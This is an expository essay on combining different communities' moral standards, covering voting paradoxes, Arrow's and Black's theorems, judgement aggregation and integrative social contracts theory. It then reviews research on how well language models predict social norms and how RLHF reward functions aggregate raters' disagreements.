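B ranks 10 last because its members think that merely repaying a favour is more insulting than ignoring it. A and C prefer 10 to 15, A and B prefer 15 to 0, and B and C prefer 0 to 10. Whichever return the communities choose, two of the three would rather have another. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles of this kind in 1785.

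Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that replacing majority voting with a cleverer rule does not remove the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that one might want a rule for combining rankings to meet:

- It works whatever rankings the voters have.
- It always produces a collective ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
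- No voter is a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.
- The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how voters rank those two.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five. Giving each community as many votes as it has members would remove the cycle in the example, but only because A's 60 votes always outweigh the other 40. If A's members vote together, A is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

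Some voting methods avoid cycles by giving up the last condition. The Borda count, for example, gives an option three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. If B truthfully ranks 15 first, 10 second and 0 third, a return of 10 wins with seven points, while 15 gets six and 0 gets five. If B pretends to rank 10 last, all three options tie at six points. The method's inventor, Jean-Charles de Borda, is said to have told critics of this weakness that he had meant the method for honest people.

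Duncan Black found a more useful exception in 1948. Suppose the options lie on a line, and each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then always produces a consistent ranking, with the median voter's favourite first. The earlier cycle arose because B ranked the middle return, 10, last. If B instead ranks the returns 15, 10, 0, all three communities meet Black's condition. A return of 10 then beats 15 with the votes of A and C, and beats 0 with the votes of A and B.

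With an even number of voters there may be no single median, but Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that adding imaginary "phantom" voters with fixed preferences can solve this. If only B and C were voting, adding a phantom who wanted 0, 5 or 15 would make that number the outcome, so whoever chooses the phantom's preference decides how strict the rule will be.

### Standards are not rankings

Black's theorem is about preferences, which a norm may not supply, so it may not justify using the median. For example, the norm that a receiver owes at least 10 separates acceptable returns from unacceptable ones, but it does not rank 10 above 15, since both are acceptable.

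This can change the result. Suppose each community votes for a return only when its standard permits that return and forbids the alternative. Between 10 and 15, A and C abstain and B votes for 15, so 15 wins. It also beats 0, with the votes of A and B. The strictest standard wins instead of the median one. Black's theorem gives 10 only if A and C also dislike seeing receivers pay more than they owe, and a survey of what people think is owed would not show whether they do.

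Arrow's theorem also assumes that voters rank the options. Grades carry more information than rankings, because someone who calls one return good and another terrible reveals more than a preference for the first. With an odd number of voters, ranking the options by their median grades meets versions of all five conditions adapted to grades. The appropriateness ratings in the coordination method are grades, so researchers could in principle combine communities' ratings this way. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem had left out the possibility of grading.

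However, the grades must mean roughly the same thing to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if people can have very different thresholds for awarding a grade, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies again. This is a concern for comparisons between countries, because survey researchers struggle to tell a lenient standard from a habit of giving high ratings.

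The philosopher Susan Hurley gave another reason why Arrow's theorem might not apply to moral questions. She argued that a moral criterion ranks the options in a fixed way, while voters can change their rankings, so a rule for weighing criteria does not have to handle every possible ranking. Her argument does not extend to communities, because their norms do change, as the survey of 90 societies found for crying and flirting. A rule for settling a single dispute between known standards can ignore rankings that nobody holds, but a lasting rule has to allow for rankings that communities may adopt later.

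### Accepting the reasons but rejecting the conclusion

Communities also have reasons for their standards, and combining those reasons can create a problem even without rankings. Suppose the three communities agree that a receiver owes 15 if and only if the statements in the first two columns below are both true.

| Community | Passing on money is a favour, not a gamble | A favour creates a debt of half of what it produces | The receiver owes 15 |
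|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Community A thinks that a favour creates a debt only for the amount given, so the receiver owes 10. Community C thinks that the sender was gambling, so the receiver owes nothing. Each community is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for returning 15 and a majority rejects returning 15. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and philosophers call it the discursive dilemma.

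List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that other rules besides majority voting have the same problem. They considered rules that accept any combination of consistent judgements, treat all participants alike and treat all statements alike. Treating statements alike means that the collective judgement of a statement depends only on who accepts it, and in the same way for every statement. No such rule can guarantee collective judgements that are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them.

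One response is to vote only on the reasons and accept whatever conclusion follows. Here that produces a duty to return 15, which two of the three communities reject. Voting on reasons can even produce a duty that none of the communities recognises. Suppose three employees are considering whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority accepts each condition for doing so, but every employee rejects one of the conditions and therefore opposes giving up the rise. Voting on the reasons would impose the sacrifice on all of them.

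Voting on the conclusion avoids this but leaves the group without a coherent explanation for its decision. The communities could instead endorse only statements that very large majorities support. List and Pettit report that, for three linked statements, requiring more than two-thirds support guarantees consistency. With three communities, all three would have to agree, and they don't all agree on any statement in the table.

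*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting produces consistent judgements if the voters can be arranged in a line so that, for every statement, those who accept it all stand on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of voters, the majority then always agrees with the median voter, whose judgements are consistent. A, B and C cannot be arranged this way for the statements in the table.

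It is possible if the communities judge only the amounts. From the lowest standard to the highest, the communities are C, A and B. A and B think the receiver owes at least 10, but C does not. Only B thinks he owes at least 15. The majority therefore thinks he owes at least 10 but not 15, which is A's standard. This argument for the median is better than the one from Black's theorem because it uses only what the communities think is owed and assumes nothing about their preferences.

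In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) compare the theorem about judgements with Arrow's and conclude that neither simply follows from the other. A ranking can be rewritten as a set of judgements, such as "10 is better than 15". Converting judgements into a ranking is harder, because a community's judgements identify the set of answers it accepts but not how it ranks all the other sets. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, also says that social choice theory's usual treatment of preferences cannot explain the discursive dilemma.

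Researchers who have asked people only what they think is owed can therefore apply the results about judgements directly, but they must add assumptions about preferences to apply Arrow's or Black's theorem. The discursive dilemma will be a problem mainly when they try to combine the communities' reasons as well as the amounts.

### Leaving communities their own standards

Many disputes do not require a single rule. If two members of B play the trust game, they can use B's standard, and two members of C can use theirs. The business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee developed this idea into integrative social contracts theory, which they intended mainly for managers working across cultures. *Precis for Ties that Bind* (Donaldson and Dunfee, 2000) describes companies, industries and economic systems as moral communities held together by "contracts" that are often unspoken. It places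 a hypothetical universal contract above these local ones, with terms that all rational people would supposedly accept.

A local norm has to be authentic before it can bind anyone. Most members of the community must approve of following it, and most must follow it. The Moldovans' rule about swimming pools would fail this test because they all break it, even though they all believe in it. Members must also have a right to voice (to speak against the norm) and a right to exit (to leave the community). These rights are supposed to justify holding dissenters to a norm they dislike, and they exclude rules that people follow only out of fear.

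Communities can develop their own authentic norms within what the theory calls moral free space. Hypernorms limit this space. They are principles so basic that people can use them to judge all other norms. In *Can Hypernorms Be Justified?*, Scherer (2015) describes three kinds. Procedural hypernorms protect voice and exit. Structural ones support political and social institutions, for example through rights to property and fair treatment under the law. Substantive ones concern what is fundamentally right and good.

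If reciprocity were a hypernorm, C could not keep its rule that a receiver owes nothing. A and B could still require different amounts, because both demand some return. A hypernorm can also rule out a caste restriction no matter how many people support it, whereas taking a mean or median counts the restriction as one more standard.

Hypernorms do not settle a dispute between two acceptable norms. Suppose a sender from D passes on 10 to a receiver from B. The receiver thinks he must return at least 15, and the sender thinks it would be wrong for him to return more than 10. Donaldson and Dunfee's 1999 book, *Ties That Bind*, offers six rules of thumb for such cases, and the table applies them to this one.

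| Priority rule | What it suggests here |
|---|---|
| A deal within one community follows that community's norms if it does not seriously harm outsiders. | Nothing, because the players come from different communities. |
| Communities' own customs for resolving such conflicts apply, with the same proviso about outsiders. | It depends on whether B or D has one, such as deferring to guests. |
| The norm of the more extensive community takes priority. | 15, because B has 30 members and D has 20. |
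| Norms that are essential to the economic environment take priority over norms that could damage it. | Some repayment, since senders might otherwise stop sending. |
| A pattern of agreement among the competing norms counts in its favour. | 10, if A's norm is also relevant, because A and D both name that amount. |
| Precise norms usually take priority over vague ones. | Nothing, because both norms are precise. |

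Two of the rules conflict, and there is no formula for weighing them against each other. A manager who applies them still has to use judgement, but she will at least have to say which considerations she relied on.

### Can anyone identify a hypernorm?

Hypernorms keep the theory from approving whatever a community accepts, so applying it requires a way to identify them. Donaldson and Dunfee list eleven types of supporting evidence, including consistency with major religions and philosophies, the laws of many countries, and the support of international business organisations. They also list three types of counterevidence, such as a conflict with a widely recognised human right. They presume that a principle with enough supporting evidence is a hypernorm.

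Scherer objects that the list is arbitrary, since nothing explains why it has eleven items rather than ten or twelve. The list also doesn't weight its items, so a manager cannot tell what to do when religious teaching and industry standards conflict. Many of the sources reflect the interests of powerful groups. For example, a global business association's support for a principle may mainly show what its richest members want.

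The examples in *Ties That Bind* do not remove these doubts. On discrimination, the book puts international standards above local law, including the Saudi law that then barred women from driving. But it does not treat truth-telling as a hypernorm that binds market researchers who hide that a company hired them. Religions, philosophies and legal systems widely support truth-telling, so Scherer reasonably asks why it does not qualify. Mayer and Cava's earlier *Social Contract Theory and Gender Discrimination* (1995) found no hypernorm in Donaldson and Dunfee's writings up to then that condemned even blatant sex discrimination where local norms tolerated it.

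Dunfee conceded in 2006 that some people applying the theory had met "nontrivial difficulties in identifying hypernorms". The best reply is that the list was meant to provide clues rather than proof. Agreement between many traditions creates a presumption, which other evidence can defeat. People can also recognise a clear case without agreeing on the ultimate source of morality. Someone who appeals to God and someone who appeals to human dignity can both conclude that no local custom justifies slavery.

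That reply works for slavery, but managers mostly need help when the evidence conflicts, and then the list only helps them know where to look. Scherer proposes justifying hypernorms through open argument under fair procedures. Donaldson accepted in 2017 that he and Dunfee had said too little about taking part in public reasoning. Freeman and Harris (2009), in *Creating Ties That Bind*, likewise asked for an account of how people connect local contracts to hypernorms. Fair discussion would give weaker groups a better chance to object, but it cannot guarantee that they will be present or that anyone will agree.

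### Who gains from each approach

People who know how their answers will be used may distort them. The mean is especially vulnerable to this. If B's 30 members claim that a receiver owes all 30 units, the mean that counts people equally rises from 10.5 to 15, the amount they wanted. The same exaggeration raises the mean that counts communities equally from 8.3 to 13.3 but leaves the median at 10.

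B can still change the median community by splitting up, without anyone lying about what is owed. If it divides into three communities of ten people, the five standards are 0, 10, 15, 15 and 15, and the median becomes 15. Taking the median across people instead of communities prevents this, because 60 of the 100 people still say 10, but it leaves B and C with no influence as long as A's members agree with each other.

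| Approach | Whom it favours | Effect on small communities | How people can manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, counting people equally | Large communities and those with extreme standards | They have little influence | Exaggerating |
| Mean, counting communities equally | Members of small communities | Each counts as much as a large one | Exaggerating or splitting up |
| Median person | The majority, if there is one | Majorities can ignore them | Changing who counts as a member |
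| Median community | Communities near the middle | They have an equal vote, but one with an unusual standard usually loses | Splitting up |
| Strictest standard | Senders | Any one of them can bind everyone | Forming a stricter community |
| Only common duties | Receivers | Any one of them can block a duty | Forming a community that requires nothing |
| Voting on the reasons | Communities that share the majority's reasons | They have an equal vote if communities count equally | Misreporting a reason |
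| Separate standards with hypernorms | Communities with established norms | They keep their norms at home | Choosing where to make a deal, or influencing international codes |

C believes that favours create a debt of half of what they produce, but it could manipulate a vote on the reasons by denying this. Only B would then accept the statement, and the duty to return 15 would disappear.

If the communities must share one rule about an amount, the median of their standards is usually a better choice than the mean. The median is normally a standard that somebody holds, and no community can move it closer to its own standard by overstating its position. Whether to use the median person or the median community depends on why the communities matter. Counting people is a sensible default when the boundaries between communities are disputed, because otherwise whoever draws the boundaries can decide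 the outcome.

Keeping the standards separate is better for C, whose ten members would lose almost any vote. They can keep playing by their own rule among themselves, unless a hypernorm forbids it. But a receiver who wants to keep all 30 units would have a reason to insist on playing in C, and a sender from B might not learn about C's rule until she had lost her money. Separate standards therefore work best when both players know beforehand which community's rule applies and either can refuse to play.

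## Experiments on whether language models track norms or average behaviour

Combining several communities' standards requires knowing what those standards are, and surveys are slow and expensive. A large language model might offer a faster, cheaper way to find out. Such a model learns to predict the next word from huge amounts of text, in which people describe both what they do and what they think of it. It could predict one well and the other badly, so it matters whether an experiment compares its answers with people's behaviour or with their judgements.

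### Predicting what people do in games

Developers usually build language models in two stages. They first train a base model only to continue text, then train it further on answers that people approve of. This produces an aligned model, the kind most people use. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models to see which kind better predicted 10,050 decisions people made in repeated games.

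There were four kinds of game. In bargaining, players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that lost value with each delay. In persuasion, a seller urged a buyer to purchase products of varying quality over 20 rounds. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchanged price offers. In the matrix games, players played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or the "battle of the sexes", in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.

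For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the game so far, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, such as "accept" and "reject". They measured how closely these probabilities correlated with people's choices. They dropped a comparison between two models if either put too little probability on valid answers or both predicted poorly, which left 235 of the 480 possible comparisons. They also ran the test on matrix games that people had played only once and on choices between two lotteries, which involve no opponent.

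| Decisions | Base model predicted better | Aligned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Repeated negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| All repeated games | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models still won by about five to one when both models received identically formatted text, so the format of the prompts does not explain their success in repeated games. Telling the models to predict what a human would do, or to play as a selfish or fair-minded person, also made little difference.

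The history of play seems to matter more than the type of game. In the first round of bargaining, aligned models won 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. Negotiation and persuasion showed the same reversal.

Shapira and colleagues explain this by what the further training rewards. In theory, it turns the base model's probability of an answer, π₀(x), into a new probability proportional to

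π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the answer's score for approval, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the base model. Suppose that after an opponent cheats, a base model gives retaliation a probability of 60 per cent and forgiveness 40 per cent. If forgiveness scores one point higher and β is 0.5, the aligned model gives forgiveness 83 per cent. People may like that answer better, but it is a worse prediction if most players retaliate.

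### Two meanings of "normative"

The study calls aligned models "normative" but uses the word in two senses. One is behaviour that the people who rate models' answers approve of, such as cooperation. The other is Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only her own. These senses conflict in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because raters would presumably approve of cooperating, while in equilibrium both players defect.

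In the one-shot games, aligned models' predictions correlated with equilibrium play at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for base models. People's own choices correlated with equilibrium play at 0.62. Aligned models may therefore have outperformed base models by giving textbook answers, which would not show that they had learned what people consider right.

Equilibrium and raters' approval both differ from community norms. An equilibrium depends only on the payoffs, and a rater's preference for a polite chatbot answer doesn't show what members of her community owe one another in a bargaining game. The study also did not compare the models with anyone's judgement of how the players ought to behave. It provides strong evidence that aligned models misjudge average conduct in long interactions, but only weak evidence that they predict norms better than base models do. Researchers could test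 their predictions of norms directly by having people rate each choice by the coordination method and seeing which kind of model comes closer to the ratings.

The findings may also not apply to every model or opponent. The researchers could test only models whose developers had published both versions, and the people in the repeated games played against language models, usually without knowing it.

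### Predicted returns in the trust game

In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) studied what share of the money 20 models predict a receiver will return. They wanted to find each model's prior, the distribution of returns it would predict before seeing any evidence.

The researchers used a chain of questions because asking once would have given them only a single number. They showed a model five past transactions and asked what fraction the next receiver would return. They then used the answer to simulate five new transactions, showed the model those, and repeated this for 30 rounds from nine starting points. Because the model saw only five transactions at a time, the influence of the starting point faded and the model's own tendency remained.

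The arithmetic shows why. The senders in each batch passed on $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, which the experimenter tripled, so the receivers had $75 in all. If a model's prior is a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, and the receivers return R dollars, its updated estimate is

(a + R)/(a + b + 75)

With a = 6.3 and b = 10.7, the prior has a mean of 37 per cent. If receivers return $45 (60 per cent), the estimate is 56 per cent. The next batch then averages about 56 per cent, which lowers the estimate to 52 per cent, and the chain keeps drifting towards 37 per cent.

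GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution, which had a mean of 37.2 per cent. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each produced a distribution with two peaks.

The human benchmark here measures how much receivers returned. It comes from Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis, so its spread probably reflects differences between experiments more than between receivers. A model that matches it predicts the average return well, but the average return in Rome matched neither standard that students there held. The prompt covered only what a receiver would do, so the models' answers cannot show how they would have answered a question about what he owes.

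Yan and colleagues also varied the description of the sender. GPT-4.1 predicted that receivers would return about 18 per cent to a sender who was neither warm nor competent, 20 per cent to one who was only competent, 34 per cent to one who was only warm and 45 per cent to one who was both. The researchers did not check these figures against people's behaviour. People might repay cold senders less without thinking that they owe them less, so a model that based its advice to receivers on such predictions could treat a prejudice as a norm.

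### Predicting Americans' judgements

Other experiments use judgements as the benchmark. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), by Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, uses ratings by 555 Americans of how appropriate 37 behaviours are in 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. Each person rated 50 of the 555 combinations from 0 to 9, and the models estimated the average rating for every combination.

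GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the average human rating by 0.68 points on average, and each of the 555 participants' own ratings was further from it. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each came closer to the average than at least 98 per cent of participants.

This comparison favours the models, because they were estimating the average while the participants were giving their own ratings. A woman who thinks kissing at the cinema is fine counts as inaccurate even if she knows that most people disagree. Strimling and colleagues argue that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting a shared standard, but that would not be true of dissenters.

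*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* describes a fairer test, in which 320 people also estimated the average American rating. The six models still clearly outperformed the average person. People tended to give extreme answers even when estimating an average. Averaging their estimates made them much more accurate because different people made different mistakes, but averaging the models' estimates helped little because the models made similar mistakes. Combinations of human and model estimates were the most accurate.

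Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. Strimling and colleagues found that all four models rated mumbling at the cinema below 2, while Americans rated it 4. "Mumbling" usually sounds like a criticism, but in a cinema it may be the most considerate way to talk. The models also rated kissing there between 6.1 and 7.5, while people rated it 4.6, perhaps because films and novels show it so often.

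Since models share mistakes, their agreement is poor evidence that they are right. If a researcher used several models as informants, cultural consensus theory could give them high competence scores because they make the same errors.

### Predicting differences between countries

A model that estimates American norms well may not know how norms differ in other countries. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested four models against the survey of everyday norms in 90 societies. Each model estimated every society's average rating for each scenario, such as singing on a bus.

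| Model | Correlation with ratings of different scenarios in one society | Correlation with ratings of one scenario in different societies | Estimated differences between societies as a share of measured differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 47% |

The models were good at estimating which behaviours a society finds more acceptable than others. They were poor at estimating which societies find a given behaviour more acceptable, and their estimates made societies look more similar than they are. The first result is less impressive because people in different societies rank these behaviours in much the same order, so a model could score well while ignoring which society it was asked about.

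Random error in the survey explains little of this, since correcting for it and for variation in the models' answers raised the correlations across societies only to between 0.26 and 0.40. National habits in using the rating scale could explain some of it, but they would affect all behaviours, and the models' accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's estimates had an average correlation across societies of 0.62 for kissing and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues found that the models did better on behaviours people consider vulgar, and suggest that people may write more explicitly about how societies differ on these behaviours.

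Asking in the local language helped modestly. It also made the models' estimates differ more between societies, but not consistently in the right direction. Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide a good test because people there had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the differences between the two countries, whether asked in English or Arabic.

When the researchers named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.6, came closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. A user who does not mention her country may therefore get advice based on a model's idea of American manners. That idea may be inaccurate, because each model's default ratings were closer to the survey ratings from at least three other countries than to those from the United States.

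The models were also poor at estimating how norms had changed over twenty years. They got the direction of change right in 46 to 65 per cent of cases. Always guessing that norms had become more permissive would have given the right answer in 56 per cent, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better.

This study measures models against people's judgements, though mostly those of students. The reliance on students probably does not explain the weak results, since GPT-5 did hardly any better when the researchers asked it to estimate students' ratings. Newer models may do better.

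### Advice, stereotypes and agreement

People usually ask a model for advice rather than a rating. Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, collected 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio programme on which a panel, usually of three guests, advises listeners. One woman, for example, asked what to do about a partner who kept meeting his former girlfriend without telling her. The researchers identified each course of action that a panel or a model recommended or advised against, and measured how often the panel and the model agreed.

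Mistral Small 3.2, a fairly small model, agreed with the panels more than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash did, so a more powerful model is not necessarily closer to local opinion. One of the two measures counts agreements as a share of everything that the model or the panel suggested, so offering many extra ideas also lowers a model's score. The panels' advice is an imperfect guide to Danish norms because the guests are often celebrities or politicians and may avoid giving controversial opinions on air.

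Models can also describe norms too vaguely to distinguish one country from another. For *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025), GPT-4 and people from China, India, Iran and the United States read plots of films from those countries and wrote down the norms they found. GPT-4's norms were significantly more generic, though not necessarily wrong. They were also less stereotyped, but the stereotypes returned when the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict whether people from a particular country would agree with a norm.

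A group of AI agents (language models that can act and respond to one another) may understate disagreement too. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to repeat an experiment in which groups of people chose a principle for distributing income without knowing what their own income would be. Both people and AI agents preferred to maximise overall income while guaranteeing a minimum, but the AI groups settled on this principle much more often. The results also changed with the model and the language used to describe the agents' characters. Someone who used such a group in place of a community could therefore find a consensus that the community does not have.

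### What people expect of machines that act for them

People may hold a machine to a different standard than a person, so even a model that knew a community's norms perfectly might not know how to behave. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, used the coordination method to test whether the standards differ, with samples chosen to represent the British and American populations.

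In the first experiment, 1,153 British participants rated how appropriate different ways of dividing £10 were in the dictator game. Some read about a person who divided the money herself, and others about a person who had delegated the decision to a language model. Participants considered an equal split the most appropriate in both cases, but they rated eight of the eleven possible splits as less appropriate when the model made them. The difference was largest when the other player got £4, at 0.21 points on a scale from −1 to 1.

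The rating of an equal split also fell, by 0.20 points. An equal split is fair to both players, so participants may have been objecting partly to the delegation itself. Ratings fell further for splits that favoured the dictator, which suggests that people also think it worse to be selfish through a machine.

The second experiment used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. 1,505 American participants rated how appropriate it would be to reject each offer. Their ratings did not differ significantly between rejections by a person and rejections by a language model, so people did not seem to object to a machine enforcing fairness on someone's behalf.

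Participants considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a language model than the same offer from a person, but the difference was significant only for offers of more than half the money. Niszczota and Antoniou had predicted a stronger effect for low offers. People apparently think it is acceptable to reject an unfair offer whoever makes it, but find rejecting a generous offer more acceptable when it comes from a machine than from a person.

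These experiments measured a norm about AI agents directly, unlike the studies of models' predictions, but they covered only two Western countries. Communities that disagree about bribery or gossip may also disagree about which decisions a person can leave to a machine.

### Working out a rule that nobody has stated

Models can learn about queues and tipping from text, but a newcomer to a workplace or an online forum often meets rules that nobody has written down. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem in *Reading the Room*. Two AI agents answered difficult exam questions and discussed their reasoning, following a hidden rule in everything they wrote. A third agent, the newcomer, could improve its answers by joining the discussion. If its message broke the rule, the others replied only "No response."

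The researchers used 48 arbitrary rules, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". The newcomer was very unlikely to have learned in training that a group would enforce such rules, so it had to infer them from the others' messages and from how the others treated its messages.

At first, the newcomer had only a memory of the last ten discussions, which included examples of the rule in use. It largely failed to follow the rule, even when it ran on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet. Its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30 per cent.

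Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", which rewrites the newcomer's draft to fit the group's rule. They tried several designs. The simplest edited the draft to resemble the members' messages, and another inferred the rule and wrote it down before editing. A third compared accepted messages with rejected ones, and a fourth kept a record of what each member seemed to believe about the rule. Adding a module greatly improved rule-following, but the results varied widely with the kind of rule and the model running the module.

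Members of real groups also have habits that nobody enforces. The researchers therefore gave individual members habits that had no effect on whether the others would answer, such as writing entirely in lower case. The modules copied these habits along with the rule, and those that followed the rule best also copied the most habits. In one case, the rule required only a particular symbol, but the module's written description also listed a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish" as requirements. Modules designed to attend to rejections still copied habits, but somewhat less.

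Copying everything can be sensible when it has no downside, since it ensures that the newcomer includes whatever the rule requires. To test this explanation, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words, told the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave members habits that took many words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. A newcomer that could identify the rule should have dropped the sonnet and kept the rule. Instead, accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply, by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the model that had done best as a module. Preschool children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, according to research that Wynn and colleagues cite.

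The newcomer could in principle have separated the rule from the habits. If a member who uses capital letters still gets answers, the group does not require lower case. The newcomer could also have dropped one feature at a time to see when the replies stopped. But the experimenters fixed how often it watched and how often it took part, so it could not watch for longer when it was unsure. An agent with that choice might do better.

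The test was also easier than real life in some ways, because the group had a stable rule and its members refused to answer whenever the newcomer broke it. Human communities often don't punish people who break a norm, and their members may hold a standard they seldom meet. A newcomer who learned only from conduct and sanctions could miss such a norm.

Recalling a known norm and identifying a new group's norm are therefore different abilities. A model can estimate how Americans rate singing on a bus because its training text contains many people's judgements of such behaviour. To identify an unfamiliar group's norm, it has to set aside its default assumptions and distinguish what members require from what they merely do. High accuracy on the 555 American scenarios is not evidence that a model can do this. If members can state their rule, a developer can ask them and give the model the answer.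 The model most needs the second ability for rules that members recognise only when someone breaks them.

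## Public consultations and feedback data used to set AI behaviour

Developers of language models already combine people's standards, whether or not they mean to. To align a base model, they usually collect many thousands of comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers. When those people disagree, the training has to settle the disagreement somehow.

### How comparisons become one standard

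The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model writes two answers to a question and a rater picks one. From many such choices, the developer fits a reward function, which gives each answer a score, r. The fitting assumes that a rater prefers answer y to answer z with probability

1/(1 + e^(r(z) − r(y)))

so two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win, and a wider gap makes the choice more predictable. The developer then trains the model to give answers with high scores.

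Suppose that 70 raters come from community A and 30 from community B, and that they compare two answers to each of ten questions about manners. On every question, all of A's raters prefer one answer and all of B's prefer the other. A's answer gets 70 per cent of the choices each time, so the reward function scores it higher by ln(70/30), or 0.85. The scores would be the same if all 100 raters belonged to a single community and were unsure, each picking that answer 70 per cent of the time. The reward function therefore doesn't show that a minority holds a settled view.

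The next stage of training can increase B's loss. In the formula for an aligned model's probabilities, a larger β keeps the model closer to the base model. If the base model gives both answers equally often, the formula gives B's answer a probability of 30 per cent when β is 1 and 3 per cent when β is 0.25. Some developers also replace the raters' choices with the majority's choice before fitting the scores, which makes the data look as if all 100 people had preferred A's answer.

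### The voting rule inside the reward function

When there are only two answers, the one that most raters prefer gets the higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens when there are more than two. If the developer has unlimited comparisons and can score each answer separately, the fitted scores rank the answers by a version of the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. This favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, and critics complain that it rewards blandness. If the developer instead labels each comparison with the majority's choice, the scores follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win.

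The Borda count breaks Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on how voters rank those two. This is a practical problem for language models because they produce many versions of the same answer. In the table, the options for one of the ten questions include slightly worse copies of B's answer. All 100 raters prefer B's original answer to the copies, and A's members still prefer their own answer to both the original and the copies.

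| Answers in the comparison | Borda score of A's answer | Borda score of B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A's and B's | 70% | 30% |
| With one copy of B's | 70% | 65% |
| With two copies of B's | 70% | 77% |

In the last row, B's answer ranks first, although 70 per cent of raters prefer A's answer to each of the others and nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. Someone still has to decide how to measure that resemblance, which is hard because changing one word can turn advice into an insult.

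A real reward function also has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it cannot adjust each score separately. As a result, it can violate an even weaker condition, unanimity, by ranking one answer above another when every rater prefers the second. This can happen because the same parameters also have to fit many other comparisons, which can push the two scores in the wrong direction. The proof shows that such cases exist but does not establish how often they occur in commercial systems.

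Comparisons also leave out how much people care. If raters split evenly between two answers, they may all be nearly indifferent, or they may belong to two camps that detest each other's choice. One comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases, but two can under some assumptions about how preferences vary.

Some of the alternatives in the survey would not help B. Nash learning from human feedback searches for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote. It handles majority cycles well, but when one answer beats every rival, it always gives that answer, so B would still lose all ten questions. Another approach fits several reward functions whose combined choices reproduce the split among raters, then picks one at random for each reply. Users would see B's answer 30 per cent of the time, which is proportional, but a member of B would still get A's answer in seven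 conversations out of ten.

### Choosing from a narrow menu

Raters can express a standard only if one of the answers they are shown reflects it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, no number of comparisons will reveal this difference.

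Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each, three of which the researchers had written or edited to express different values. The contrasts included traditional versus secular values, and an emphasis on security versus self-expression. Preferences varied widely within each country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. The models' English answers were nearly all secular and self-expressive, and matched the preferences of only 41 per cent of people.

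A set of four answers drawn from a model included a traditional answer only 15 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60 per cent.

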